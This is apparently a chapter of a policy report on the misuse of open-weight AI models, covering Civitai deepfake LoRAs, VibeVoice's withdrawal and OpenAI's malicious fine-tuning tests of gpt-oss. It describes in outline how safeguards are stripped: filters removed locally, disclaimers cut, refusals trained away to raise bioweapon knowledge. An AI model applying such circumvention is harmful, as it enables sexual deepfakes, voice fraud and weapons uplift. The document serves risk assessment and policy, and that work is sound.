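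The foundation linked the problem to open models. Its 2023 report discussed Stable Diffusion by name and described offenders downloading free image software and running it offline, where no company could detect what they were doing. In 2025 its analysts thought some of the videos came from freely available models that offenders had fine-tuned on real abuse material.

The headline counts do not separate the images and videos by model, however, so they can't be used to work out what share came from Stable Diffusion or from version 1.5. The 2023 figures cover one forum, which the analysts chose because they knew about the problem there, and the rise from 13 videos to 3,440 reflects better video generators as well as more offenders. Offenders could make composite images before 2022, but each one took editing skill and time, and an open model that runs at home reduces both. On that evidence the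 marginal risk is substantial, although nobody knows how many of these images would exist if Stability AI had kept the weights on its own servers.

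## Image models of real people: removal from Civitai and re-upload elsewhere

People who downloaded Stable Diffusion soon began making small add-ons that let it generate images of a specific person. Most of them shared these add-ons on Civitai, a site for image models that opened in November 2022. By November 2024, the site had 12 to 13 million visitors a month, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026). Civitai banned all models of real people in May 2025, the same week it lost the ability to take card payments.

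### A likeness in a small file

Most of the add-ons are LoRAs, named after a training method called low-rank adaptation. An image model keeps its weights in large matrices of numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning can change all of these weights and produce a whole new model. LoRA training leaves each original matrix W unchanged and learns two much thinner matrices, B and A. To generate an image, the program uses W + BA in place of W.

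If W is a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, it holds a million numbers, while a 1,000 by 8 matrix B and an 8 by 1,000 matrix A together hold 16,000. The creator shares only B and A. These need the base model to work, but anyone can already download it.

Faceswap users had to train a new model for each pair of people. With a LoRA, one person trains the model and thousands of strangers can use the file to put the same woman in any scene they describe. Training a LoRA is also fairly easy. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) report in *Deepfakes on Demand* that some creators used as few as 20 photographs, and that one tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes on consumer hardware.

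### What the Oxford researchers counted

Hawkins and his colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute collected Civitai's records of every model that its creator had tagged "Celebrity". An initial check suggested that almost all of these models were meant to produce realistic pictures of identifiable people. By the end of December 2024 there were 34,439 models with the tag, with 14.9 million downloads, an average of about 430 each. Creators uploaded almost 2,400 of them that month.

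One account had uploaded 975 of the models, while about half of the 2,804 accounts had uploaded only one. The tag also covered people who were hardly celebrities. More than 1,000 models had an Instagram tag, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

The researchers then looked more closely at two families of base model, Stable Diffusion and Flux (released by Black Forest Labs in August 2024). They searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with those names, dropped copies and rarely downloaded files, and read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349. About 2,080 depicted real people, 1,884 of them on Civitai and 197 on Hugging Face. Judging by the name, 96% of these models depicted women.

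A second team, Wagner and Cetinic (2025), reached a similar total by a different method in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*. Using Civitai's own flag for models of real people, they counted 33,804 add-ons in January 2025, about 15% of all add-ons on the site. After merging duplicates and discarding uncertain cases, they identified 8,243 different people.

The number of models that people used for sexual images is harder to determine. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and far fewer had "nude" or "nsfw". But Civitai already banned sexual pictures of real people, so creators had a reason to avoid those tags. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and could not see what anyone did with a downloaded file. Their count also leaves out models that people kept or shared privately. Some of the models they counted may appear on both sites. Their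 comparison of downloads is weak because Hugging Face reports monthly figures and Civitai reports lifetime ones.

### Civitai's rules before the ban

Civitai's earlier policy prohibited showing real people in any "mature or suggestive context", banned realistic depictions of minors, and let people ask for their likeness to be removed. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reported that the site's own image generator also began blocking requests that paired a celebrity's name with sexual terms.

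These rules applied to pictures on Civitai's pages and requests to its servers. A creator could publish a model of an actress as long as she was clothed in the sample pictures, but anyone who downloaded it could generate whatever pictures they liked on their own computer. Hawkins and colleagues call this a loophole. They quote a creator who wrote that a model of an adult performer was trained on explicit pictures and that its output would tend to be explicit too.

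Civitai could enforce a rule about models when it tried to protect children. Under its child-safety commitments, it reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed for realistic pictures of minors. Civitai did not give adults the same protection. The site even ran a leaderboard for creators of celebrity models, according to Wagner and Cetinic, and users could tip creators in Buzz, a currency they bought from Civitai.

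### The payment companies

Payment companies had tolerated this kind of business for some time. An earlier 404 Media article, *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn*, reported that Stripe refused sex workers as customers but processed payments for sites that produced non-consensual AI pornography.

Pressure from payment processors became visible in 2025. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that Civitai had banned several kinds of extreme content, stopped creators from earning money on real-person content and made that content harder to find. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* later reported that, despite these changes, card payments would stop on 23 May, after which users could not buy Buzz or start a membership.

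On 22 May Civitai announced it was removing all models and images of real people. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) calls this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and says the removal had to be finished that week. The ban covered private individuals and public figures, clothed or nude, and included fan art of Indiana Jones because the character has Harrison Ford's face.

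Civitai also cited new laws, including the US Take It Down Act, signed that week, and the EU's AI Act. Neither required it to delete a model of a clothed film star. The laws and 404 Media's long series of articles about the site may have made payment companies more nervous, but the payment talks explain the deadline and the breadth of the ban much better than the laws do.

### The copies on Hugging Face

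Civitai gave uploaders a short time to retrieve their files. Users had begun organising an archive on Discord earlier in May, and they moved many of the models to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model". An index on another website listed the person each file depicted.

In July, a reporter used Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models to find more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* says that Hugging Face did not answer repeated requests for comment. The list included a digital fingerprint of each file. By computing the same fingerprints for the files it stores, Hugging Face could have found exact copies without interpreting their names, though not altered ones.

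It is less clear whether Hugging Face's rules banned the models. Hawkins and colleagues quote a clause against content published "without the explicit consent of the people represented" and conclude that all the real-person models they found there probably broke it. 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly forbade such models. A model made for sexual images broke the rules on either reading, because Hugging Face separately banned sexual content made without consent.

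Another outlet, Transformer, sent Hugging Face a list of specific model addresses for its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. The company's head of communications told Transformer that staff were always working to identify violations and that people should report them. Hugging Face then removed some of the listed models, but as of 24 July 2025 it had left others online and had not banned the most prolific uploaders.

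A year later Hugging Face faced similar complaints about Spaces, small web applications that let visitors run a model in the browser. The watchdog AI Forensics asked the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces to undress a woman in a synthetic picture, and seven did. Its report *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) found that only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of checking the output.

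The researchers also set up their own Spaces, which they did not advertise as sexual. Of the requests these Spaces received, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. This is some of the best evidence of how people use a neutral-looking tool, though visitors to an image editor may differ from people who download celebrity models.

Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Hugging Face about the findings on 30 July 2026. In her letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), she cited press reports that the company had acknowledged a "gap" in developers' use of safeguards but said it could not technically filter requests or scan output across the whole platform, and she asked what it had tried. Six days later AI Forensics announced a prototype that tests whether a Space can produce intimate images. The prototype doesn't refute the company's claim,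 because testing each application once is different from monitoring every request, and easier, but it does show another way to find the offending Spaces.

### Availability before and after

No one has published a consistent series of counts across the ban. These are the nearest figures:

| Date | Host | Number of models | What the researchers or reporters counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Civitai | 34,439 | Models tagged "Celebrity" |
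| December 2024 | Hugging Face | 197 | Stable Diffusion and Flux models of real people, without rarely used ones |
| After May 2025 | Civitai | At least 50,000 deleted | Models of real people |
| July 2025 | Hugging Face | More than 5,000 | Re-uploads of models deleted from Civitai |

The number deleted is plausible. At December's rate, creators would have added roughly 12,000 models between the Oxford count and the ban, and some models of real people never had the "Celebrity" tag.

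About one in ten of the deleted models had reappeared on Hugging Face within two months. The counts of deleted and re-uploaded models are both minimums, so the true share could be higher or lower. The copies were harder to come across than the originals because searching Hugging Face for an actress's name would not find them.

Other models moved elsewhere. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that many Civitai users went to Tensor.Art, a similar site, until it "temporarily" restricted celebrity models in July 2025, also under pressure from payment companies.

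*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined sexual image models shared on 4chan, almost 60% of which were LoRAs of particular individuals. Nearly all the links led to one archive, and 63% of the archived models had disappeared from their original host at least once but were still available. The researchers conclude that hosts should concentrate on stopping such models before publication. That is sensible advice, but the 63% figure doesn't measure how often removal fails, because forum users share links that work, and a model that vanished completely would not be in the sample.

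*It Takes a Forum* (2026) found a brief rise in the sharing of models and related resources on 4chan in July and August 2025, and suggests that some of it may have moved there because of Civitai's ban. The timing fits Tensor.Art's restrictions at least as well. The paper's chart of requests begins on 9 June, after Civitai's ban, so requests before and after the ban can't be compared. Many people asked others to make images for them and few received them, which suggests that some users still could not, or would not, make their own.

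Civitai's models had been downloaded nearly 15 million times by the end of 2024, but no comparable total exists for the re-uploaded copies. If most former users never found the archive, the ban greatly reduced use even though thousands of files survived.

### Laws against images

The Take It Down Act, the law Civitai cited, makes it a federal crime in the United States to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic synthetic ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

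The Act does not prohibit publishing code or weights that can make the images, or making an image and keeping it private. It exempts good-faith disclosures of images for legitimate scientific or educational purposes.

Britain has gone further. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence to share intimate deepfakes without consent or threaten to share them, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create them or ask someone else to (Kingsley Napley, 2026). Platforms must now also remove reported intimate images within 48 hours and prevent their re-upload, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). None of these rules applies to someone who only publishes a model.

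### Laws against tools

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* does apply to that person. Since 29 June 2026 it has been an offence in England and Wales, with a maximum sentence of three years in prison, to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for use as a generator of purported intimate images. A "thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", which is broad enough to cover code, a full set of weights or a LoRA.

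Whether a file is illegal depends on whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think it was made or supplied for that use. A LoRA with nude sample pictures would be an easy case. A model of an actress with clothed samples would be harder, though a court could consider its description and the uploader's other files. The developer of a general image model could argue that it was made for something else, and GitHub's rule similarly exempts general-purpose tools.

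Anyone charged has a defence if they can prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent. Those steps are hard to specify for downloadable weights, because users can remove a filter. The Act has no general exemption for research. It protects work to prevent, detect or investigate crime, along with the security agencies and the regulator Ofcom, so someone building a detector for the police is in a better position than someone who publishes a model to study its biases. Downloading a model for study is not part of this offence.

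Under a separate protection, hosts commit no offence by storing a user's file if they did not know what it was and promptly remove it once they find out. A host subject to the Act that received a list like Transformer's and left the files online could lose that protection. A government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes another new offence, which covers models optimised to produce child abuse material.

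The European Union's ban, part of a package of amendments to the AI Act, applies from 2 December 2026. The European Commission had not proposed the ban. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the member states' governments added it in March 2026, and the European Parliament adopted its own version.

Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) describes the ban that negotiators agreed on in May. The ban covers putting a system on the market in order to create non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material, and also putting one on the market without reasonable measures to prevent this. The second part could affect a general image generator whose developer never intended the abuse. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also describes the final text as covering more than systems designed to create such material.

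An open-source licence does not avoid the ban, because the AI Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices. But the ban applies to AI systems, and the Act treats a model as a component of a system. The ban may therefore not cover a LoRA file published on its own, though it clearly covers a website that generates fake nudes of people. The Act's market rules also apply to supply in the course of a commercial activity, whether free or paid, so a hobbyist who gives away a file may fall outside them.

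The AI Act generally exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as research done before a product reaches the market. These exemptions protect a laboratory experiment better than a public download, which other people can use for anything. For child abuse material, Orrick also mentions a defence under national law for people who have a legal right to act.

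### Payment pressure compared with developers' rules

Stable Diffusion's licence banned harassment, and Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, yet uploads of real-person models kept growing until the end of 2024. The loss of a payment processor led Civitai to remove the models within weeks. Financial pressure did more than the licence to reduce their availability on Civitai, the largest host.

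A developer's rule can work when a host runs the model for its users. In July 2025 Stability AI prohibited sexually explicit uses of its models, and Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that the core models would be removed from the site's image generator. People who had downloaded the weights could still run the models themselves. The policy change came two months after the ban on models of real people, so it can't have caused that ban.

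Pressure from payment processors works on hosts that need card payments from the users who want the models, such as Civitai, which sold Buzz and memberships. Neither 404 Media nor Transformer describes similar pressure on Hugging Face, which removed models that journalists had listed for it and relied on further reports to find others.

Pressure from payment companies is also indiscriminate. Among the re-uploaded models, 404 Media found two of Vladimir Putin, which someone might want for satire. Civitai's ban treated these the same as models of private citizens, and at first it had no exception for people who consented to the use of their own likeness. Civitai said it was working on standards for verifying consent that might let some models return. A payment company can also change its position without publishing its reasons, whereas a person accused under a law can dispute its wording in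 court.

Neither approach stops someone who is willing to train a new model of a particular woman, which takes a set of photographs and perhaps an evening. The ban has more effect on people who would have downloaded a finished model but won't make one, and the millions of downloads before the ban suggest that there were many of them.

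## VibeVoice: Microsoft withdraws its speech code

Microsoft published VibeVoice, a general speech model that can imitate almost anyone from a short recording, on 25 August 2025 and took much of it down ten days later. Cloning a voice with such a model requires no further training, so it can take less work than making a model of an actress to share on Civitai, which required training a LoRA on her photographs.

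*VibeVoice Technical Report* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns a script into a conversation of up to 90 minutes with as many as four speakers. The researchers intended it for podcasts and audiobooks, and warned that people could also use it for impersonation, fraud and disinformation.

### From a short recording to a long conversation

The user supplies a recording of each speaker and a script that marks who speaks each line. The program then works in a loop:

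1. An encoder compresses each recording into a series of short lists of numbers that capture the sound of the voice.
2. A language model, adapted from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, processes these lists together with the script and works out what should come next.
3. A smaller network starts from random noise and refines it in ten rounds into a new list of numbers.
4. A decoder turns that list into about 0.13 seconds of sound. The program feeds the result back to the language model and returns to step 2.

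VibeVoice can generate long recordings because its encoder compresses the audio. The encoder reduces 24,000 measurements a second by a factor of 3,200, to 7.5 lists of numbers a second. Ninety minutes of speech then needs 40,500 lists, which fit within the smaller version's limit of about 65,000 items. At 50 lists a second, the rate of some other speech models, the same speech would need 270,000. Microsoft trained the larger version with half the limit, so it stops at about 45 minutes.

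Peng and colleagues asked 24 people to rate eight conversations for realism, expressiveness and enjoyment on five-point scales. The larger version of VibeVoice averaged 3.76, just ahead of a Google system at 3.66, and the smaller version averaged 3.54. The best of the earlier open models in the test averaged 2.99. The study did not ask listeners whether a voice could pass for a particular person, so the ratings don't measure that.

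Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026) give better evidence on imitation in *VibeVoice*, a later version of the paper. They used software to score how closely the generated voices matched the recordings, with higher scores for closer matches. In conversations of up to 12 minutes, the larger VibeVoice model scored 0.75 and the smaller one 0.60. CosyVoice 2, an open model from December 2024 that they ran piece by piece, scored 0.73, but it got 4.3% of the words wrong, compared with 0.7% for the larger VibeVoice model.

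VibeVoice probably added little for a criminal who wanted to fake a short message in someone's voice. It would have helped more with a long fake interview, where sentences generated separately and then joined together sound unnatural.

### Ten days online

Microsoft released the larger weights on 26 August. According to *VibeVoice* (2025), the page of a community backup, Microsoft deleted them from Hugging Face on 4 September, along with the whole GitHub repository. That day, the backup's maker posted a copy of the code from about two days earlier. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, a later mirror of the models, dates the removal to 5 September, but the backup's maker was writing as it happened.

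On 5 September Microsoft reopened the repository without the code. It said that people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" and that it had disabled the repository "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible." Microsoft could not have met that condition, because people already had copies of the model on their own computers.

In December, a copy of the page kept by the GitHub user ivanrdg, *VibeVoice*, still had this wording. By May 2026 the notice on Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) page ended differently. It was still dated 5 September, but Microsoft now wrote only that it had "removed the VibeVoice-TTS code from this repository" (TTS stands for text-to-speech). Microsoft may have edited the notice simply because the repository was no longer disabled and now held other models. But the new wording no longer suggested that the code might return.

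Microsoft did not describe the misuse in either version. The fullest account is a single line that replaced the installation instructions in its documentation, reproduced in *VibeVoice-TTS*: "Disabled due to widespread misuse." "Widespread" is stronger than the "instances" in the notice, but the line includes no figures or examples and identifies no victims.

Outsiders therefore can't tell whether people were committing fraud or making jokes. Microsoft's terms, as they appear in *VibeVoice-7B-hf*, a community copy of the larger model, prohibit cloning a real person's voice without recorded consent, even for satire or advertising, so celebrity parodies made without that consent would have counted as misuse. Other laboratories deciding whether to publish a speech model know that something went wrong in this case, but they don't know what to test for in their own models.

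### What Microsoft removed and what stayed public

Microsoft removed the public demonstration, the larger weights and the code that generates speech, but it left the smaller weights on Hugging Face. In August 2026 anyone could still download them from Microsoft's *VibeVoice-1.5B* page, and the model files had not changed since their upload a year earlier. In July 2026 Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection showed about 35,100 recent downloads of this version.

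The smaller version also clones voices, but less accurately. Microsoft may have thought these imitations were too weak to be dangerous, but it hasn't explained the choice. Withholding the code while leaving the weights available is only a small obstacle to using the model, because other people host the same code.

Several projects kept VibeVoice in use after Microsoft withdrew the code. The community fork preserves Microsoft's code and adds unofficial software for fine-tuning, and brenth82 (2025) copied that fork in *VibeVoice*. *VibeVoice ComfyUI*, an add-on for a popular image and audio program, had depended on Microsoft's repository, so its developers put the missing code inside their own project. *VibeVoice Hindi 7B* is a community copy of the larger model, fine-tuned to speak Hindi, which Microsoft's version did not support.

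Microsoft also had less legal power over these copies than Meta had claimed over LLaMA, because it had released VibeVoice under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute the work. The person who uploaded *VibeVoice 7B* made this argument on the model's page and invited any rights holder who disagreed to send Hugging Face a copyright complaint. Microsoft also published a list of forbidden uses, although the MIT licence contains no such restrictions.

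The removal did not delay anyone willing to look for a copy. The number of people who didn't look is unknown and, as with DeepNude, can't be worked out from the number of copies.

Microsoft had reason to expect this. In 2024 its researchers published a language model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it within hours because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people downloaded the model before it was deleted and then put it back online. The VibeVoice code was public for ten days, which gave people more time to copy it.

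### A speech model without its voice encoder

On 3 December 2025 Microsoft released a new model that starts speaking about 0.3 seconds after receiving text and handles one speaker for around ten minutes. This time Microsoft left out the encoder, which turns a recording into numbers the model can use. According to Microsoft's *VibeVoice Realtime 0.5B* page, it did this to stop users adding their own voices.

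Users choose from ready-made voices instead, and AEmotion Studio counted 25 of them. Anyone who wants a different voice has to ask Microsoft's team. Access is therefore gated only for adding voices, and the rest of the model stays open.

Leaving out this part of the model is also a stronger safeguard than a filter, which users can turn off. A skilled programmer might be able to build a substitute for the missing part. The bigger weakness is that Microsoft still distributes the smaller model from August, which accepts recordings, so nobody needs a substitute.

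The restriction doesn't seem to have deterred many people. In July 2026 the real-time model had about 649,000 recent downloads, 18 times as many as the older model. This suggests that a developer can withhold voice cloning and still serve a large demand for synthetic speech. The counts don't prove that users had no interest in cloning, because automated downloads inflate them and the newer model is also faster and smaller.

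In January 2026 Microsoft added a speech-to-text model, and by March it was also available through the *VibeVoice-ASR* page in Microsoft's Azure catalogue. Transcription carries little risk of impersonation. The original research was accepted for ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, and the published paper still links to Microsoft's GitHub repository for the code. The speech generator is no longer there, so researchers who want to repeat the experiments have to use a copy hosted by someone else.

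### The watermark and the spoken disclaimer

Microsoft lists two further safeguards for the real-time model. Every audio file is supposed to include a spoken disclaimer, such as "This segment was generated by AI", and an inaudible watermark that lets others verify where the audio came from. The page for the community copy of the larger model lists the same two safeguards, plus a log of users' requests, which can't cover people who run the weights on their own computers.

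AEmotion Studio claims that all these measures are built into the weights and survive in its mirror, but offers no test. Microsoft's page for the real-time model gives no detection rate either. If the program instead adds the disclaimer after generating the speech, a programmer can leave that step out, as users could with Stable Diffusion's classifier. If the model learned to produce the disclaimer, fine-tuning might weaken that behavior. Either way, the spoken disclaimer is easy to cut from a recording.

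A watermark is harder to notice and so harder to remove, but it helps only someone who has saved the audio and can get it checked. A person who gets a phone call in a relative's cloned voice has to decide immediately whether to believe it.

Watermarks have another gap. If an actor's recordings carry a protective watermark, an attacker can still feed one to a cloning model and get new speech in the actor's voice without the mark. *Defending Unauthorized Voice Cloning with Watermark-Aware Codecs* (Zhao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) proposes training open speech models to refuse any recording that has the watermark. That could help if developers adopted it before publishing their weights, but it can't change copies of VibeVoice that people already have, and most people's voices are online without any watermark.

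### Developers that withheld their speech models

Microsoft had been more cautious in January 2023, when it announced VALL-E, which could imitate a voice from a three-second sample. It published neither the code nor the weights. Meta also withheld the code and weights for Voicebox in June 2023, citing the risk of misuse. In March 2024, OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, which needed 15 seconds of speech, about a year and a half after first developing it. OpenAI gave access to a small group of partners, who had to get each speaker's consent.

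How long these decisions delayed public access depends on which open model counts as comparable. Tortoise, a free program from 2022, could already imitate a voice from several short clips, though slowly. In September 2023 the start-up Coqui published the weights of XTTS, which needed only a few seconds of speech. If XTTS is the comparison, withholding VALL-E delayed access by about eight months and withholding Voicebox by about three. OpenAI announced Voice Engine half a year after XTTS became public.

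A stricter standard is performance on the same tests. On its page for the real-time model, Microsoft compares it with two of the withheld systems, using short English sentences:

| Model | Weights | Words wrong | Similarity to the sample voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALL-E 2 | Withheld | 2.40% | 0.643 |
| Voicebox | Withheld | 1.90% | 0.662 |
| VibeVoice Realtime | Public, without the encoder | 2.00% | 0.695 |

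An open model had therefore caught up by December 2025 at the latest, and probably a year earlier. On a second test, CosyVoice 2 made slightly more errors than the real-time model (2.57% against 2.05%) but matched the sample voice slightly better (0.652 against 0.633). If the two are about equal, withholding Voicebox gained around 18 months, and withholding VALL-E 2, which Microsoft announced in June 2024, gained around six. The estimate is rough because it links scores from two different tests, and none of the developers tested whether the voices fooled anyone.

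Meta and OpenAI used some of that time to prepare. Meta described a classifier that could tell Voicebox's output from real speech, and OpenAI urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. That change would help against every cloning model, open or closed, but OpenAI could not make banks adopt it.

The OECD's *Microsoft's VALL-E 2 AI Voice Cloning Raises Security Concerns* (2024), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, classes VALL-E 2 as a hazard because no one had reported any misuse. Microsoft kept the weights on its own machines, so outsiders had no opportunity to misuse them.

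### Voice fraud and the tools behind it

Criminals were using cloned voices before any of these models existed. Microsoft's *Protecting the Public from Abusive AI-Generated Content* dates the fraud with the faked chief executive to 2019, three years before even Tortoise. Abusers have used hosted services too. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received phone calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the primary. The man who made the recording said he had used ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic speech online.

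Neither case involved VibeVoice, and Microsoft didn't mention fraud in its notice. As with LLaMA, the marginal risk depends on what hosted services would refuse to do. If a hosted service only requires new customers to tick a box confirming consent, a fraudster has little need for an open model.

Tracing a fraud to a particular model is also difficult, because victims rarely record the call and telephone lines reduce sound quality, which may damage a watermark. Microsoft is best placed to say how it learned that people were misusing VibeVoice, since it saw enough to withdraw the code. Even a rough, anonymized breakdown of those cases, if published, would show whether the main problem was theft, harassment or parody, and whether leaving out the encoder was the right fix.

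## gpt-oss: testing the worst case before publishing weights

Microsoft found out how people would misuse VibeVoice only after publishing it in August 2025. That same month, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Before the release, OpenAI researchers had tried to build the most dangerous version that an attacker could make.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the plan on 31 March, according to ActuIA, and the model was due in June. He attributed the first postponement to "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*. On 12 July, shortly before the new date, he postponed the release again, this time for more safety tests and a closer look at "high-risk areas", and didn't set another date, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely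 over safety concerns* (2025). His colleague Aidan Clark wrote, "This one can't be deprecated."

In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, which it hosts, after outsiders found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss, which OpenAI could not take back. The paper puts downloads of the larger version at more than 3 million a month.

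OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August, 24 days after the second postponement. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two sizes. The larger has 117 billion parameters and fits on a single high-end processor, while the smaller has 21 billion and runs on machines with as little as 16 GB of memory. Both come under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, along with a usage policy. OpenAI was under pressure to publish something. According to the headline of Goldman's *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (2025), the company wanted to stop being on the "wrong side of history."

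### Why the shipped model is the wrong one to test

Developers of open models had usually reported how often the finished model refused dangerous requests. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that developers had historically dealt with malicious fine-tuning by ignoring it.

Refusal rates describe the model as released, but an attacker can use an altered version instead. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), the OpenAI paper on the tests, gives a clear example. On a set of long questions about creating biological threats, gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score did not measure its knowledge. A version that OpenAI had altered scored higher than human experts.

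OpenAI made one altered version of gpt-oss that refused almost nothing, and trained others further in biology or computer security. It kept these versions private and published only an outline of how it had made them.

The tests assume an attacker with technical skill, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. This is the right attacker to worry about, because someone with fewer resources would get less out of the weights and someone with many more wouldn't need them. Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" applies the same reasoning to the publication of papers.

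However, METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models and reviewed the method, notes that OpenAI did not ask it to consider better-funded actors. A biology start-up might retrain the model extensively for legitimate reasons and publish the result. An attacker could then build on that version without needing the start-up's money.

OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss to the "High" level in its risk rules, and whether the release would significantly advance the dangerous biological abilities of open models. In biology, "High" means a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. The rules also cover a model's ability to speed up AI research, but Wallace and colleagues left that out of the worst-case training because they thought gpt-oss was far from "High" in this area and that a little more training would not change this.

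### What the altered versions could do

Real tests of this ability would mean letting people try to make weapons, so OpenAI used questions about the skills such a person would need. Its four main tests in biology were these:

| Test | What the model has to do | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Answer questions about the stages of creating a biological threat | 20% | Above |
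| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on things that practitioners know and rarely write down | 80% | Below |
| ProtocolQA | Find the error in a published laboratory procedure | 54% | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find the error in a procedure that is not available online | 36.4% | Below |

So the altered model had a great deal of knowledge but was worse than good scientists at working out why an experiment had failed. Wallace and colleagues also compared it with o3, a model that OpenAI offered only as a hosted service and had rated below "High". The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three tests. The two scored about the same on a further set of tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks.

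The finding that gpt-oss was no better than o3 was less reassuring than it would have been a few months earlier, because in July OpenAI had begun treating a newer hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology. OpenAI could monitor the use of ChatGPT Agent and ban accounts, but it could do neither for gpt-oss.

For the second question, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three open models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most tests, at least one of them scored close to gpt-oss. The true difference was probably even smaller, because OpenAI had not trained the other models to be dangerous or given them the same tools.

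The exception was TroubleshootingBench, on which both the original and the altered gpt-oss did significantly better than the open rivals. It is awkward that the clearest lead appeared on this test, because experts had written it from procedures they had used themselves so that models could not have seen the answers. "No significant advance" is a fair summary of the four tests together, but it is less well supported for hands-on laboratory problems than for book knowledge.

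In computer security, OpenAI trained a version of the model on 264 hacking puzzles and tested it on professional-level ones, where it scored three percentage points below o3. None of the models could break into any of five simulated networks without help. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them, which is feasible for someone searching public code for flaws but would be easy to detect in an attack on a live system.

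Most of the model's failures had little to do with security. It mishandled time limits, used its tools badly and abandoned promising approaches. This explains why extra training in hacking helped so little, and it means a later model with better general habits could be much more dangerous even without that training.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed the true worst case. Their training data was small, their tools were basic, and an attacker might add back the biological texts that OpenAI had removed. I would add that the tests used the methods of mid-2025, and people will be able to apply later methods to the same weights. A developer that can't recall a model needs a margin below its limit, and it is hard to tell from the published results how large OpenAI's margin was.

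### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method, and they sent 22 recommendations. OpenAI says it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers marked as urgent. It added training data on faulty laboratory procedures, created TroubleshootingBench, replaced an outdated virology test, and separated the questions a model got wrong from those it refused.

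OpenAI turned down three urgent recommendations from reviewers. One was to give the model several tries at every test and keep the best, but OpenAI expected little gain from this beyond what it had already tried. Another was to measure how far an open model could fill in the answers that a closed model refuses to give. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its test questions because most of the questions were harmless stand-ins.

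The third was to drop ProtocolQA, because it reflects real laboratory work imperfectly. METR explains that the test mattered because o3 had beaten the experts on all but ProtocolQA in an earlier set of four biology tests, so whether a model counted as "High" seemed to depend largely on one skill. OpenAI kept the test and added the new one, on which o3 also fell short of the experts.

METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine of those, while METR's own table shows eight. Their more serious disagreement is over the threshold for "High". METR asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI answered that it decides by weighing all the evidence. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders therefore can't tell what score would have stopped the release, although they can see that gpt-oss scored below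 the experts on three tests.

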